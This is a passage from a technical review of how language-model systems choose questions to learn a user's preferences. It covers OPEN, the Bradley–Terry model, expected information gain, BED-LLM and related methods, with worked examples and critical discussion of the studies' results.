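2. **Starting belief.** The program draws a set of "personas". Unlike the biographies in STaR-GATE, each one is just a list of ten weights, which are positive for topics that the imagined reader likes and negative for topics they dislike.
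3. **Choice of question.** The program considers pairs of imaginary articles, each covering two topics, and picks the pair with the highest EIG.
4. **Wording.** GPT-4 turns the pair into two specific headlines with one-sentence descriptions, and the respondent chooses one.
5. **Update.** The program gives more probability to the personas that were likely to make the same choice, then returns to step 3.

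GPT-4 scores each real article on the ten topics, and the statistical model compares the scores to predict which article the user will choose. If each topic is either present or absent, there are only 45 possible two-topic articles and 990 pairs of them, so the calculation takes little compute.

The ranking in step 1 reflects how much a topic is likely to matter, not whether a particular reader likes it. *Supporting High-Stakes Decision Making Through Interactive Preference Elicitation in the Latent Space* (Eichelbeck, Voigt and Althoff, 2026) adapts this step for people looking for a home to rent. Its program draws each weight from a normal distribution centred on zero, with a narrower spread for features lower in the ranking.

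Eichelbeck and colleagues also tested whether the language model could set the weights itself. It interviewed simulated tenants, who then made 25 comparisons between homes in Madrid. The system ordered 61.3% of pairs correctly when it started from the ranking, but only 48.8%, no better than guessing, when the model set the weights directly. A single hand-written set of weights for everybody reached 60.5%, so the personal ranking added almost nothing. The researchers suspect the shared weights did well because all their simulated tenants wanted a low rent.

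### The Bradley–Terry model

OPEN gives an article a score, or *utility*, by multiplying its value on each topic by the persona's weight for that topic and adding up the results. The *Bradley–Terry model*, named after a 1952 paper by Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry, turns the scores of two options into the probability of choosing one over the other:

$$U(x)=w\cdot x,\qquad P(a\succ b)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(U(a)-U(b))}}$$

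Here *x* is the article's list of topic values and *w* is the persona's list of weights. The probability of choosing an article depends only on the difference between the two scores. Equal scores give each article a 50% chance, a gap of 1 gives the higher-scoring article a 73% chance, and a gap of 2 gives it 88%. The formula therefore supplies the error rate that a Bayesian questioner needs, which falls as the gap grows.

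Suppose there are two topics and two equally likely personas, and the system asks the respondent to choose between a science article and a sport article.

| Persona | Weights (science, sport) | Probability before | Chance of choosing science | Probability after the answer "science" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Science reader | (2, 0) | 0.50 | 0.88 | 0.88 |
| Sport reader | (0, 2) | 0.50 | 0.12 | 0.12 |

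The overall chance of the answer "science" is 0.5 × 0.88 + 0.5 × 0.12 = 0.5. After that answer, by Bayes' rule, the probability that the user is the science reader becomes 0.5 × 0.88 / 0.5 = 0.88. The entropy of the belief falls from 1 bit to 0.53. It would fall by the same amount after "sport", so the EIG is 0.47 bit.

Stronger preferences would make the question more informative. With weights of 4 instead of 2, each persona would choose its favourite 98% of the time, and the EIG would be 0.87 bit. With weights of 2, repeating the question after the first answer would add only 0.21 bit, so the system would usually do better to ask about a topic it knows less about.

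The real system has many personas. After each answer, it fits a normal distribution to the reweighted personas and draws new ones from it, which keeps any single persona from ending up with all the probability. The fit also simplifies the belief. In the example, the new personas' weights would centre on 1.76 for science and 0.24 for sport, each with a standard deviation of 0.65. If the program draws the two weights separately, as the paper's formula suggests, some new personas will like both topics or neither, which the original belief ruled out.

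### The study with newspaper readers

Handa and colleagues assigned 39 to 48 people from Prolific to each condition. Participants answered questions for five minutes, then chose between the two *New York Times* articles in each of 15 pairs. Everyone saw the same pairs, which showed each article's headline and opening lines and covered subjects from cooking to the fighting in Myanmar.

The score, time-integrated delta accuracy, resembles the area measure used for GATE, but it counts how many of the 15 choices the solver predicted correctly instead of averaging probabilities. Greater confidence alone therefore does not raise the score.

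The conditions make it possible to change one part of the system at a time.

| Held constant | Options compared | Better option |
|---|---|---|
| Questions chosen by OPEN | Linear model or GPT-4 as solver | Linear model |
| Linear model as solver | Comparisons chosen by EIG or written by GPT-4 | Chosen by EIG |
| OPEN's choice of questions and its linear model | Questions in words or as raw feature values | In words |
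| GPT-4 as solver | Open-ended questions or pairwise comparisons | Open-ended, by a wide margin |

The second row is the best evidence for calculating EIG. Both versions asked for pairwise choices and used the same solver. GPT-4 could see the ten features and the earlier answers when it wrote its comparisons, but it chose less useful ones. In another condition, where GPT-4 wrote comparisons without a feature list, one participant complained that it should have asked them to compare their earlier choices with each other. A person who likes both science and sport reveals the relative weight they give each only when they have to choose between the two.

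The first row is harder to interpret. Handa and colleagues conclude that language models are still poor at learning preferences from a series of choices, but the score subtracts each solver's own starting accuracy. GPT-4 may be able to guess which headlines are popular before the first answer, while the linear model, whose weights are centred on zero, should start close to 50% and have more room to improve. Some of the linear model's lead could come from this lower starting accuracy.

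The predictions were clearly worse without the wording step, when participants had to interpret lists of feature values themselves. One participant reported being "thoroughly confused". The language model therefore improved the predictions by wording the questions, even though it did not choose them.

The last row complicates the case for pairwise questions, because when GPT-4 made the predictions, open-ended questions did far better than pairwise ones, including those OPEN had chosen. The complete OPEN system still had the highest score. The linear model can learn only from choices between two options, so no condition gave it the open-ended replies. The study therefore shows that pairwise questions with a linear model beat open-ended questions with GPT-4, but not that pairwise questions are the better way to ask. Participants found all the methods about equally demanding.

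Handa and colleagues also asked people to rank the ten topics by importance. They turned each ranking into weights that decreased either linearly or exponentially, and these weights predicted people's choices poorly. At least part of the error comes from the ranking format rather than from people not knowing what they like, because OPEN's predictions also got worse when the researchers reduced its learned weights to a ranking. A ranking can't show that someone's first choice matters five times as much as their second, or that they avoid the topic in last place.

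With about 45 people per group, the study could reliably detect only differences of around 0.6 standard deviations or more. No group answered a fixed list of comparisons, so the study shows the benefit of using EIG over GPT-4's own choices, not over a well-designed form.

### Beliefs about items instead of features

A belief can also be about the items themselves. In *Active Preference Inference using Language Models and Probabilistic Reasoning*, Piriyakulkij, Kuleshov and Ellis (2023) gave GPT-4 a list of ten products and had it find out which one a shopper wanted. At each turn, GPT-4 proposed several yes/no questions, and the program scored eight of them by having GPT-4 answer each one as a shopper who wanted each product in turn. The program then asked the question with the lowest expected entropy, which is the one with the highest EIG.

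The paper illustrates the problem with six phone cases. GPT-4 was prompted to identify the right one, and first asked whether it was plastic, which was true of five of the six. It then asked about iPhones and three colours, using five questions in total when three are always enough. "Is it plastic?" has an expected information gain of 0.65 bits, while "Is it green?", which is true of two cases, has 0.92. GPT-4 can produce both questions, so the improvement comes from comparing their expected information gain before asking.

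The main test used 150 shopping tasks with real product descriptions. The selected questions identified the right product more often than questions from GPT-4 alone or from ReAct, a prompting method that has the model reason before it asks. Three selected questions did better than four from either baseline. The advantage began with the second question and also appeared under a more lenient score that credited similar products. GPT-4 alone gained more information only at the fourth question, because by then the selected questions had left little to find out.

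These results came from ideal conditions. GPT-4 also played the respondent, with the same prompt that the program used to predict the answers, so the predictions could hardly be wrong. The program eliminates every product that doesn't fit an answer, so if a real shopper misread one question, the program would permanently discard the right product. A Bradley–Terry belief would recover from the same mistake because it would only lower that product's probability. The method also needs up to 80 simulated answers per turn, which Piriyakulkij and colleagues accept in order to ask people fewer questions.

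*Bayesian Optimization with LLM-Based Acquisition Functions for Natural Language Preference Elicitation* (Austin, Korikov et al., 2024) introduced a more forgiving method, PEBOL. It keeps a separate estimate, between 0 and 1, of how much the user would like each item. If the user says yes when asked if they want a children's film, a language model judges how well each film's description fits that answer, and PEBOL updates its estimates. *The Lion King* might rise from 0.50 to 0.67 while *Titanic* falls to 0.33, but neither is ever ruled out. To choose the next question, PEBOL picks an item whose estimate is high or uncertain and has a language model write a question based on its description.

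After ten turns with simulated users, PEBOL scored up to 0.27 for how high it ranked the right item, where 1 means ranking it first every time. The best prompted model scored 0.17. In one sample conversation, the prompted GPT-3.5 followed a positive answer with a narrower version of the same question, then repeated that question word for word. PEBOL can use its belief about the user to explore other options. But PEBOL treats the items as independent, so its belief includes no general preference, such as "likes films for children", that could apply to a new list.

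### What ten named features buy

OPEN's belief does contain such statements, and they apply to any article that GPT-4 can score on the ten topics. Prediction then takes a few multiplications instead of another pass through a large model with the whole conversation. Developers and users can read the weights to see why the system expects someone to choose one article over another.

Wojtowicz, Nayak and Andreas (2026), in *From Weights to Words*, tested these advantages on about 900 people. A language model first wrote reasons for choosing either option in many sample pairs, then condensed them into ten named dimensions, such as emotional depth, action and humour for films. Each participant made 20 choices, either between films or between responses to moral dilemmas, and the program fitted a Bradley–Terry model to those choices.

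Among people who only made choices, the named dimensions predicted further choices better than ten random directions in the same numerical representation of the text, by 8.1 percentage points for dilemmas and 6.8 for films. They also did at least as well as a stronger baseline, the ten directions that capture the most variation in the text, so making the model readable did not reduce accuracy. The program did not choose the pairs to be informative, so these results support the use of named dimensions but do not test the method of choosing questions.

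After each choice, other participants saw what the model had inferred about three dimensions and could correct it. Letting them move each inference along a five-step scale improved accuracy by a further 2.3 points on dilemmas and 2.6 on films. Letting them only accept or remove inferences added 4.5 points on dilemmas but nothing on films. This last group still clearly preferred the profile that included their edits, so a user's approval of a profile is weak evidence that it predicts the user's choices.

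### Preferences outside the list

In OPEN, a fan of professional tennis and an amateur who wants a better serve may have the same weight for "Sports and Recreation", and no question can distinguish them. The EIG calculation doesn't account for this difference because it measures uncertainty only about the listed features. That uncertainty can become very small even when the features omit what matters most to the reader. A linear score also can't represent someone who likes political satire but dislikes both politics and satire on their own, unless the combination is a separate feature.

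It is hard to measure how much a list misses. Wojtowicz and colleagues found ten dimensions, which captured only about 15% of the variation between options in the text representation. Much of the remaining variation is surely irrelevant to anyone's choice, but the figure doesn't show how much.

*GUIDE* (Tiwari, Jabarian and colleagues, 2026) provides a more direct test. The paper extends OPEN to choosing investment portfolios and objects that features invented by a language model may not predict real decisions. Its system, also called GUIDE, starts with dimensions that its developers define and tie to measured properties of the portfolios, such as volatility and fees. It can also add dimensions during the conversation. In simulations, five types of investor answered questions for 15 turns, and each system recommended one of 75 portfolios. The table shows average regret, which is how far the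 recommended portfolio fell short of the best one for that investor.

| System | Turn 1 | Turn 5 | Turn 15 |
|---|---|---|---|
| OPEN | 0.678 | 0.560 | 0.455 |
| PEBOL | 0.651 | 0.461 | 0.348 |
| GUIDE with fixed dimensions, pairwise questions only | 0.442 | 0.233 | 0.077 |
| The same, with a starting belief based on survey data | 0.444 | 0.237 | 0.081 |
| The same, with new dimensions added in conversation | 0.279 | 0.042 | 0.027 |
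| Full GUIDE, with several types of question | 0.278 | 0.038 | 0.081 |

OPEN did badly, but the test favoured GUIDE. The simulated investors' true preferences were a weighted sum of the same portfolio properties that GUIDE's dimensions use. GUIDE also ran on Claude Opus 4.7, while OPEN and PEBOL ran on the smaller GPT-5.4-mini.

The comparison between versions of GUIDE is fairer, and it shows a large benefit from letting the list of dimensions grow, especially for unusual investors. For an investor who cared about sustainability as well as returns, the version with fixed dimensions and no survey data removed about 1% of its initial regret per turn, while the pairwise version that could add dimensions removed 24%. OPEN removed 4% per turn for this investor, so its invented features helped more than a fixed list based on real data that left out what the person wanted.

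Unlike OPEN, GUIDE can also learn from open-ended replies. A language model scores what a remark such as "I love volatility" implies about each dimension, and the program uses the scores to update the same belief that it uses for comparisons. Mixing question types gave the lowest regret at turn 5 by a small margin, but regret then doubled by turn 15. Tiwari and colleagues think that late questions of a different type disturbed a belief that was already accurate. A Bayesian belief can therefore incorporate free text, but the simulations don't show that this works better than asking for comparisons alone.

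*Adaptive Language-Guided Abstraction from Contrastive Explanations* (2024) applies a similar approach to teaching robots. When the current features can't explain a person's demonstrations, a language model suggests the missing feature and writes code to calculate it. The program then refits the weights and checks the result against the demonstrations. It adds each new feature in response to an observed failure, whereas OPEN fixes its list of features before the respondent answers any questions.

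A longer list creates a different problem, because the respondent may have no opinion on some features. *Beyond expert users* (2026) criticises earlier work for treating users as experts who can answer any question about any feature. A shopper may have a budget in mind but no view on how deep a boot's tread should be. If asked to choose between two depths, they will probably still pick one, and a Bradley–Terry model will treat the choice as evidence of a preference. Mahmud, Nakamura and Zilberstein (2024), in *MAPLE*, address part of this problem by choosing questions that are easy to answer as well as informative. They report that this made people better at answering, in tests that included planning vehicle routes.

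## Choosing questions with the language model's own predictions

OPEN can learn only about the ten topics on its list. A questioner without a list can describe someone's taste in ordinary sentences, but it can't use the Bradley–Terry formula, which predicted how each kind of reader would answer. Calculating EIG requires such predictions, which a language model can supply. Given a paragraph about someone who loves slow family dramas and hates gore, the model can estimate how likely that person is to choose a courtroom film over a zombie film.

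*BED-LLM* (Choudhury, Williamson and colleagues, 2025; revised 2026) presents a system of the same name that uses this ability to choose questions. The system works with existing language models and needs no training or feature list.

### One turn of BED-LLM

When the system asks about films, a *hypothesis* is a paragraph that describes the taste of someone the user might be. Each turn has five steps:

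1. The model reads the conversation so far and writes a varied set of hypotheses. It also keeps any from the previous turn that fit the latest answer.
2. For each new hypothesis, the model estimates how likely such a person would have been to give each of the user's earlier answers. The program discards the hypothesis if any of these probabilities is below 0.2. The remaining hypotheses get equal weight and form the belief.
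3. The model proposes eight multiple-choice questions. Each has four specific options and a fifth, "none of the above".
4. The model predicts how a person who fits each hypothesis would answer each question. The program uses these predictions to calculate every question's EIG.
5. The system asks the question with the highest EIG and adds the answer to the conversation.

Suppose the user says they avoid violent films, but the model still hypothesizes that the user is a fan of slasher films. The model then estimates that a slasher fan would give that answer only 5% of the time, so the program discards the hypothesis.

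### Unpredictable answers can be uninformative

To score the questions, BED-LLM uses the equivalent form of EIG that Rainforth and colleagues describe, which starts from uncertainty about the answer. With θ for a hypothesis, it is

$$\mathrm{EIG}(q)=H[p(y\mid q)]-\mathbb{E}_{\theta}\,H[p(y\mid\theta,q)]$$

The first term is the entropy of the predicted answer, and the second is the average entropy of the answer given each hypothesis. With *N* hypotheses of equal weight, the predicted answer is the average of their predictions:

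$$p(y\mid q)=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}p(y\mid\theta_n,q)$$

For example, suppose two hypotheses remain, that the user is a drama lover or an action fan, and the user must choose between a film full of conversation and one full of car chases. The model gives the drama lover a 90% chance of choosing conversation and the action fan 10%. The average is 50%, which has an entropy of 1 bit. Under either hypothesis alone, the split is 90/10, with an entropy of 0.47 bit, so the EIG is 0.53 bit. The original formula gives the same result.

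The second form is easier to calculate because it only needs the entropy of a choice between five options. The first form needs the entropy of a distribution over paragraphs, and nobody can list all the paragraphs that might describe a person's taste.

Choudhury and colleagues use invented values to show why both terms matter.

| Question | Entropy of the predicted answer | Average entropy given each hypothesis | EIG |
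|---|---|---|---|
| "European?" | 0.97 | 0.17 | 0.80 |
| "thrash or death metal?" | 0.89 | 0.88 | 0.01 |

Both answers are hard to predict. For a question with two possible answers, an entropy of 0.97 bit corresponds to a split of about 60/40, and 0.89 to about 70/30. If the questioner already knew which hypothesis was true, the answer to "European?" would be nearly certain, so the reply helps to tell the hypotheses apart. The answer to the question about metal would still be almost as uncertain, so the reply provides almost no information about which hypothesis is true.

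Questions about preferences often have unpredictable answers that reveal little about a person's lasting taste. For example, the answer to "Do you want something funny tonight?" may be unpredictable because people's moods change. A method that selects questions only for unpredictable answers would still rate this one highly.

Earlier systems generally left out the second term. They assumed that each hypothesis determines the answer to every question, which makes the term zero. The shopping system by Piriyakulkij and colleagues is one example. *Active Task Disambiguation with LLMs* (Kobalczyk, Astorga and colleagues, 2025) makes the same assumption about ambiguous tasks, such as a request for a function that searches a list. Its system samples possible solutions and asks the question that divides them most evenly.

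The assumption holds for code, because running a program on an input shows what it returns. Kobalczyk and colleagues acknowledge that it is less reliable for people, who may answer wrongly or not know the answer. Their method produced better results than prompting a model for questions in code generation and a guessing game, although the advantage was smaller with more capable models.

### Results on 20 Questions

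Choudhury and colleagues first tested BED-LLM on the game 20 Questions, where the questioner tries to identify a hidden target with up to 20 yes/no questions. The targets were 100 animals, 100 celebrities and 100 miscellaneous things, and the questioner did not see these lists. A separate copy of the same model answered the questions. For BED-LLM, they aimed for 15 hypotheses and 15 candidate questions per turn.

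The table shows success rates averaged over five models: GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, Llama-3.1-8B, Llama-3.3-70B and Qwen2.5-72B.

| How the system chose questions | Animals | Celebrities | Things | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompted to ask an informative question | 36% | 30% | 27% | 31% |
| Prompted to pick the most informative of several questions | 50% | 35% | 30% | 38% |
| Most even split of the hypotheses | 72% | 50% | 37% | 53% |
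| Most unpredictable answer | 75% | 52% | 40% | 56% |
| Highest EIG (BED-LLM) | 84% | 71% | 51% | 69% |

BED-LLM's average gain over the prompted model was 37.4 percentage points. The smallest model, Llama-3.1-8B, went from identifying 10% of the celebrities to 58%.

Asking the question with the most unpredictable answer produced about 24 of these points, and adding the second term of EIG produced the other 13. Prompting the models to compare questions directly gained only 7 points. The models could evidently write good questions and predict the answers, but they were poor at judging which question was best without the explicit calculation.

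The second term took about seven to ten questions to give BED-LLM a clear lead over the version that maximised unpredictability. That is more questions than most people would answer before getting a recommendation. Choudhury and colleagues suggest that good choices may take several turns to improve the results, or that useful questions become harder to find as the possibilities narrow.

All five models date from 2024, so newer ones may need less help. Kobalczyk and colleagues found that stronger models benefited less, but in the BED-LLM experiment GPT-4o gained slightly more than GPT-4o-mini (40 points compared with 36).

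### The order of hypothesis and answer

BED-LLM first writes a hypothesis about the user and then predicts how a person fitting it would answer. It could instead predict an answer first and then describe someone who would give it. In a consistent probability model the order makes no difference, because any given combination of person and answer has the same probability either way. Choudhury and colleagues point out that language models are not consistent in this way.

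Suppose a model describes a horror fan in 10% of its hypotheses, and nearly all of these people would say yes to "Do you like horror films?". The first route then gives about a 10% chance that the person is a horror fan and says yes. If asked directly, the same model might predict a "yes" half the time and, given a "yes", describe a horror fan 60% of the time. The second route then puts the same chance at 30%. The two routes represent different beliefs, so they can give the same question different EIGs.

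Choudhury and colleagues have BED-LLM generate the hypothesis first and then the answer, because the calculation needs only samples of whatever comes first but full probabilities for whatever comes second. Language models can write varied paragraphs about people, but the probability they give a particular paragraph depends heavily on its wording, and two paragraphs that describe the same taste can count as different outcomes. The probabilities of five answer options are much easier to interpret. The opposite order might be better if the answers were long essays and the aim was to identify one of two types of customer.

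The researchers tested the opposite order on 20 Questions with the three models for which they could get enough probabilities. It succeeded 32% of the time on average, compared with 64% for BED-LLM on the same models. It took 41 hours to play the 100 animal games on Qwen2.5-72B, while BED-LLM took two and a half. They considered it unworkable for film preferences, where each hypothesis is a paragraph long.

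### Why the conversation alone does not update the belief

The least compute-intensive way to update a belief is to put the conversation in the prompt and ask the model what the user might be like. Choudhury and colleagues found this unreliable because GPT-4o often proposed hypotheses that contradicted earlier answers, and it became confident in a few possibilities too early. Both problems worsened as the conversation got longer. Even before the first answer, models tended to repeat the same few hypotheses.

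To measure how much the model's unreliable beliefs reduce success, the researchers kept the EIG calculation but took the belief directly from the prompted model. The average success rate on 20 Questions fell from 69% to 25%, which is worse than the 31% achieved by prompting the model to ask a good question without calculating EIG. With GPT-4o-mini, success on animals fell from 88% to 18%.

Kobalczyk and colleagues saw the same problem in their guessing game, where GPT-3.5 proposed more animals that contradicted the answers as the number of answers grew. Its final guesses were better when the system filtered these animals out. Giving every remaining animal equal weight also worked much better than using the model's own probabilities.

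BED-LLM reduces these problems by asking for a list of different hypotheses all at once and by putting the latest answer first in the prompt. It then checks the list against the earlier answers. When the model predicts an answer for a hypothesis, BED-LLM leaves the conversation out of the prompt, because including it lowered the average success rate from 69% to 64%.

The result still only approximates Bayes' rule. Choudhury and colleagues accept this because a full update would take far more computation. Suppose the user's answer had a 90% chance under one hypothesis and a 25% chance under another. Bayes' rule would give the first more weight, but BED-LLM keeps both with equal weight.

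The filter can also be too strict. When a question has five options, BED-LLM discards any hypothesis that gave the user's choice a probability below 20%, the rate expected from random choice. If a user misreads one question, the system may reject accurate descriptions of them for the rest of the conversation, much as the shopping system by Piriyakulkij and colleagues can lose the right product.

### The film-preference experiment

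Film preferences are a harder test, because people with the same general taste can answer the same question differently. Choudhury and colleagues had OpenAI's o3 model turn the ratings of 200 real users in the MovieLens dataset into paragraphs, one per user. Each paragraph described what the user liked, sometimes enjoyed and disliked, without naming any films. A model with one of these paragraphs in its prompt then answered questions as that user.

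The questioner asked five multiple-choice questions. On each turn, BED-LLM compared eight candidate questions, with a target of at least five hypotheses. After every answer, the questioner recommended ten films based on the conversation. The respondent model rated each film from 1 to 5, in half-point steps, by how well it fitted the hidden paragraph.

One baseline prompted the model to write an informative question, and the other asked the candidate question with the least predictable answer. The researchers left out the method that divides the hypotheses evenly, because a person's taste doesn't determine every answer.

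The paper plots the average ratings without listing them. When the same model asked and answered the questions, BED-LLM was ahead of both baselines by the third question, though its lead was smaller than on 20 Questions. The most-unpredictable-answer method did about as well as simple prompting, though it had beaten prompting by 24 points on 20 Questions. Answers about taste are often uncertain even when the questioner knows the person's profile, which probably makes the second term of EIG more important here.

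As in the shopping test, using the same model as questioner and respondent makes the questioner's predictions unusually accurate. Choudhury and colleagues therefore repeated the experiment with a different model in each role. When Qwen2.5-72B asked and GPT-4o-mini answered, the recommendations from simple prompting got worse, while those from both calculated methods remained good. BED-LLM's advantage was clearest when the two models came from different families.

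This is encouraging, but GPT-4o-mini is a language model reading a tidy paragraph about a person's taste. It rated the recommendations too, so the experiment measures how well they match that paragraph, not whether the original MovieLens user would have enjoyed the films. The comparison also omits a fixed questionnaire. Five good questions about genre, mood and period might have done just as well, since o3's prompt required every paragraph to cover these subjects.

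Using too few hypotheses can also make the ranking of questions unreliable. In one 20 Questions game, the researchers ranked five candidate questions and found that ten hypotheses gave the same ranking as 85. The film experiment aimed for only five hypotheses, so some of its choices of question may have depended on which hypotheses the model happened to write.

### Predicting the answers a person has not given yet

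BED-LLM needs its filter because ordinary models update their beliefs poorly during a conversation. In *Adaptive Elicitation of Latent Information Using Natural Language*, Wang, Zollo and colleagues (2025) instead train a model to make these updates, and their method does not use descriptions of the person.

They reason that someone who knew a person's answers to every possible question would have nothing left to learn by asking. Uncertainty about a person can therefore be treated as uncertainty about their future answers. The best question is the one with the highest expected information gain (EIG) about the answers to a chosen set of *target questions*, rather than about a whole profile.

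The training data consist of questions that many people have already answered. Wang and colleagues join each person's questions and answers, in random order, into one text and fine-tune Llama-3.1-8B to predict each answer from the ones before it. The loss covers only the answers. If people who favour stricter gun laws also tend to favour action on climate change, the model learns to use a person's answer about one to predict their answer about the other.

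For a new person, the model calculates how uncertain the target answers would be after each possible answer to each candidate question. It predicts an answer and then the target, the order that worked badly in the BED-LLM experiment. But here the target is a few multiple-choice answers instead of a paragraph, and the model has been trained to predict them.

### Opinion polls

The main test on people's views used OpinionQA, a set of 1,498 multiple-choice questions on political issues from abortion to automation, with answers from American survey respondents. Wang and colleagues trained the model on 70% of the respondents and kept 15% for the final test.

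They ran 10,000 trials. In each one, they randomly chose a person the model had not seen, 20 questions the model could ask, and five target questions. The model chose its questions one at a time and received the person's recorded answer to each. No language model played the respondent, so this test is more realistic than the film experiment in that respect.

The table shows how often each system predicted the target answers correctly after four questions. It includes a second dataset of 938 mathematics questions from an online tutoring service, where the aim was to predict which option a student would choose.

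| System, all based on Llama-3.1-8B | Opinion polls | Mathematics |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained model, random questions | 40.9% | 60.1% |
| Fine-tuned to learn from examples, questions most similar in wording to the targets | 50.2% | 62.8% |
| Trained to predict future answers, questions chosen by EIG | 59.9% | 67.8% |

The 19-point gain over the untrained model on the polls comes from both better predictions and better questions. The predictions probably contributed more. When Wang and colleagues let the model choose from 25 questions instead of 10, its accuracy rose only from 59.3% to 60.7%. If better questions were the main source of the gain, a much wider choice should have helped more. Training also teaches the model which opinions are common, and it can use that knowledge without asking anything.

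A separate comparison used the same trained model with questions chosen either by EIG or at random, so only the choice of questions differed. EIG did better on the polls, the mathematics questions and a version of 20 Questions. On the polls, the relative improvement was about five times as large for target answers that fewer than 30% of people gave as for all targets. Knowledge of the population helps least in predicting rare views, and a well-chosen question can help most. But accuracy on these answers was probably low to begin with, so a large relative gain may mean few additional correct predictions.

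The same kind of comparison on 20 Questions confirms that EIG depends on reliable beliefs. With the untrained model, choosing questions by EIG reduced accuracy on rare answers by almost 15% compared with random questions. It made almost no difference with the model fine-tuned to learn from examples, and it clearly helped the model trained to predict future answers.

The trained model's confidence also closely matched its accuracy after one, four and eight answers. This could help a system decide when to stop asking questions, a decision that BED-LLM's equal weights make difficult.

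This method can only choose from existing questions, and it needs records from many people who answered the same questions. A polling company has such records, but a general assistant asked for a film or a recipe usually doesn't. BED-LLM can start with no data about users.

### Computation, candidates and looking ahead

BED-LLM needs many predictions to choose each question. With five hypotheses and eight candidate questions, the model makes 40 predictions to score the candidates, and the settings for 20 Questions require up to 225. The model also has to write the hypotheses and questions and check new hypotheses against every earlier answer. On Qwen2.5-72B, the 100 animal games took about two and a half hours with BED-LLM and 26 minutes with simple prompting. The second term of EIG adds almost no computation because it uses the same predictions as the first.

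Kobalczyk and colleagues argue that a good answer is worth much more than the computation it requires, and that computation will become cheaper. But the user still has to wait for each question, unless developers train a model to ask good questions without these steps.

BED-LLM and the basic version of Wang and colleagues' method also look only one question ahead. Wang and colleagues tested another version that takes the most promising questions, simulates how the conversation might continue after each, and picks the one with the highest total information gain. It did better than the one-step version in every comparison, but simulating whole conversations takes even more computation.

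Wang and colleagues also prove that the one-step method gathers at least 63% of the information that the best set of the same number of questions would provide, as long as answers have diminishing returns, meaning that no answer reveals more after other answers than it would have revealed earlier. They report that their model behaved this way in practice, but this isn't guaranteed. For example, asking which players someone follows is much more useful once they have said that they like tennis.

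A more basic limitation is that EIG can only rank the questions the model proposes. If all eight candidates are about genre, BED-LLM cannot learn that the user never watches anything longer than two hours. In 20 Questions, BED-LLM shows the model the current hypotheses and asks for questions that divide them evenly. It doesn't do this for films, where a few hypotheses are easy to divide and questions written to divide them may miss what matters to the real user.

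BED-LLM may also reject the right question after proposing it. If no hypothesis mentions running time, they will all lead to roughly the same uncertain prediction about whether the user minds long films. The two terms of EIG then nearly cancel, as they do for "thrash or death metal?", so BED-LLM scores the question as uninformative. It can therefore overlook a preference that none of its hypotheses mentions, even though it doesn't use a fixed list of features.

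## Training a model to ask as a Bayesian questioner would

BED-LLM repeats its calculations for every user and every question. In *Amortizing Sequential Experimental Design in Reasoning LLMs*, Kriz, Berthon and colleagues (2026) found that BED-LLM took almost 40 minutes to play one game of 20 Questions, while a model they had trained beforehand to ask informative questions took 39 seconds.

Statisticians call this *amortising* the calculation. Developers compute EIG during training, and the finished model asks good questions without computing it. This is most useful if the model's ability also carries over to new users, topics and kinds of question.

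### Pairs of better and worse questions

Mazzaccara, Testoni and Bernardi (2024) made an early attempt in *Learning to Ask Informative Questions*. They had Llama 2 7B play 20 Questions with a given list of eight possible targets, such as four birds and four weapons. At each turn, they sampled several questions from the model and had it answer each one for all eight targets. A question that split the list four against four had an expected information gain (EIG) of 1 bit, the maximum for a yes/no question.

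They paired these questions with ones that scored below 0.8 bit and trained the model on 55,000 pairs with DPO, as TO-GATE later did with whole conversations. On everyday objects from categories outside the training data, the model won 61.1% of games, up from 51.1%, and its wins took an average of 5.2 questions, down from 7.5. Fine-tuning on the good questions alone lowered the win rate to 42.2%.

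The trained model also asked better questions after a "no". When it learned that the target was not in one category, it asked about the other, whereas the untrained model's next question was often uninformative. With eight targets, three even splits and a guess are enough to win, so 5.2 questions was still more than necessary. The result is now mainly of historical interest, because the model was weak and could see every possible target, but it showed that a model can learn from EIG values computed from its own answers.

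### A Bayesian teacher for film preferences

There are too many possible tastes in films to list, but a program can keep a probability distribution over a few numbers that describe a person's taste. In *Learning What to Ask and What to Believe*, Li, Chang and Garcia (2026) built a small Bayesian program of this kind, which they call the teacher, and trained a language model, the student, to copy it.

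The main task for preference elicitation comes from a benchmark called Multi-Turn Puzzles. A simulated user has eight hidden weights between 0 and 0.9, one for each attribute of a film. As in OPEN, a film's score is the weighted sum of its attribute values. The questioner sees the attribute values of 20 films the user has watched and 40 they haven't. It can ask ten questions about which of two watched films the user prefers, then recommends one of the 40 unwatched films.

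The result is the *normalised rank* of the recommended film, which is 0 for the user's favourite among the 40 and 1 for their least favourite. A random pick averages 0.5.

The teacher's belief is a bell curve for each weight, so 16 numbers describe it completely. Write *b<sub>t</sub>* for the belief after question *q<sub>t</sub>* and answer *y<sub>t</sub>*, and θ for the eight weights. The teacher updates its belief by solving

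$$b_t=\arg\max_{b}\ \mathbb{E}_{\theta\sim b}\big[\log p(y_t\mid\theta,q_t)\big]-\mathrm{KL}\big(b\,\|\,b_{t-1}\big)$$

The expectation is higher for beliefs that make the user's answer likely, and the KL divergence penalizes moving far from the previous belief. If *b* could be any distribution, the solution would be exactly Bayes' rule. Restricting *b* to eight separate bell curves makes this a *variational* approximation, which is fast but can't record relationships between weights. For example, it can't record that, given a certain answer, a user who cares a lot about action must also care a lot about humour.

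The Bradley–Terry model gives the probability of each answer. The teacher estimates the EIG of all 190 possible pairs and asks about the pair with the highest estimate. At the end, it recommends the film with the highest score under its average weights. A whole conversation takes about three seconds on an ordinary processor.

Li, Chang and Garcia ran the teacher on 3,600 simulated users and fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on its side of the conversations. None of the hidden weights or film tables in this training data appeared in the test. Before each question, the student writes out the teacher's belief as eight average weights, one for each attribute. Every weight starts at 0.45, and in one training conversation a single "no" raises the seventh to 0.59 and lowers the eighth to 0.32. Before recommending a film, the student writes a score for each of the 40 candidates and picks the highest.

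On 1,000 test users, the student's average normalised rank was 0.10, compared with 0.50 for the untrained model, 0.07 for the teacher and 0.16 for Gemini 2.5 Pro, the best language model in the benchmark's reported results. On average, the student's recommendation ranked about fifth of the 40 films and Gemini's about seventh. Students trained in the same way on two puzzles solved 93% of sets of hidden logic circuits, up from none before training, and found a secret word in 3.4 attempts, down from 32.

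The comparison with Gemini is only rough, because Gemini had different prompts and wasn't trained on thousands of similar conversations. The untrained model scored 0.50 because every question it asked broke the format rules, so it received no answers and its recommendation was no better than a random pick. The student learned more than the format, because in a later test with a different prompt, the untrained model's questions gathered some information but its recommendations were even worse, at 0.60.

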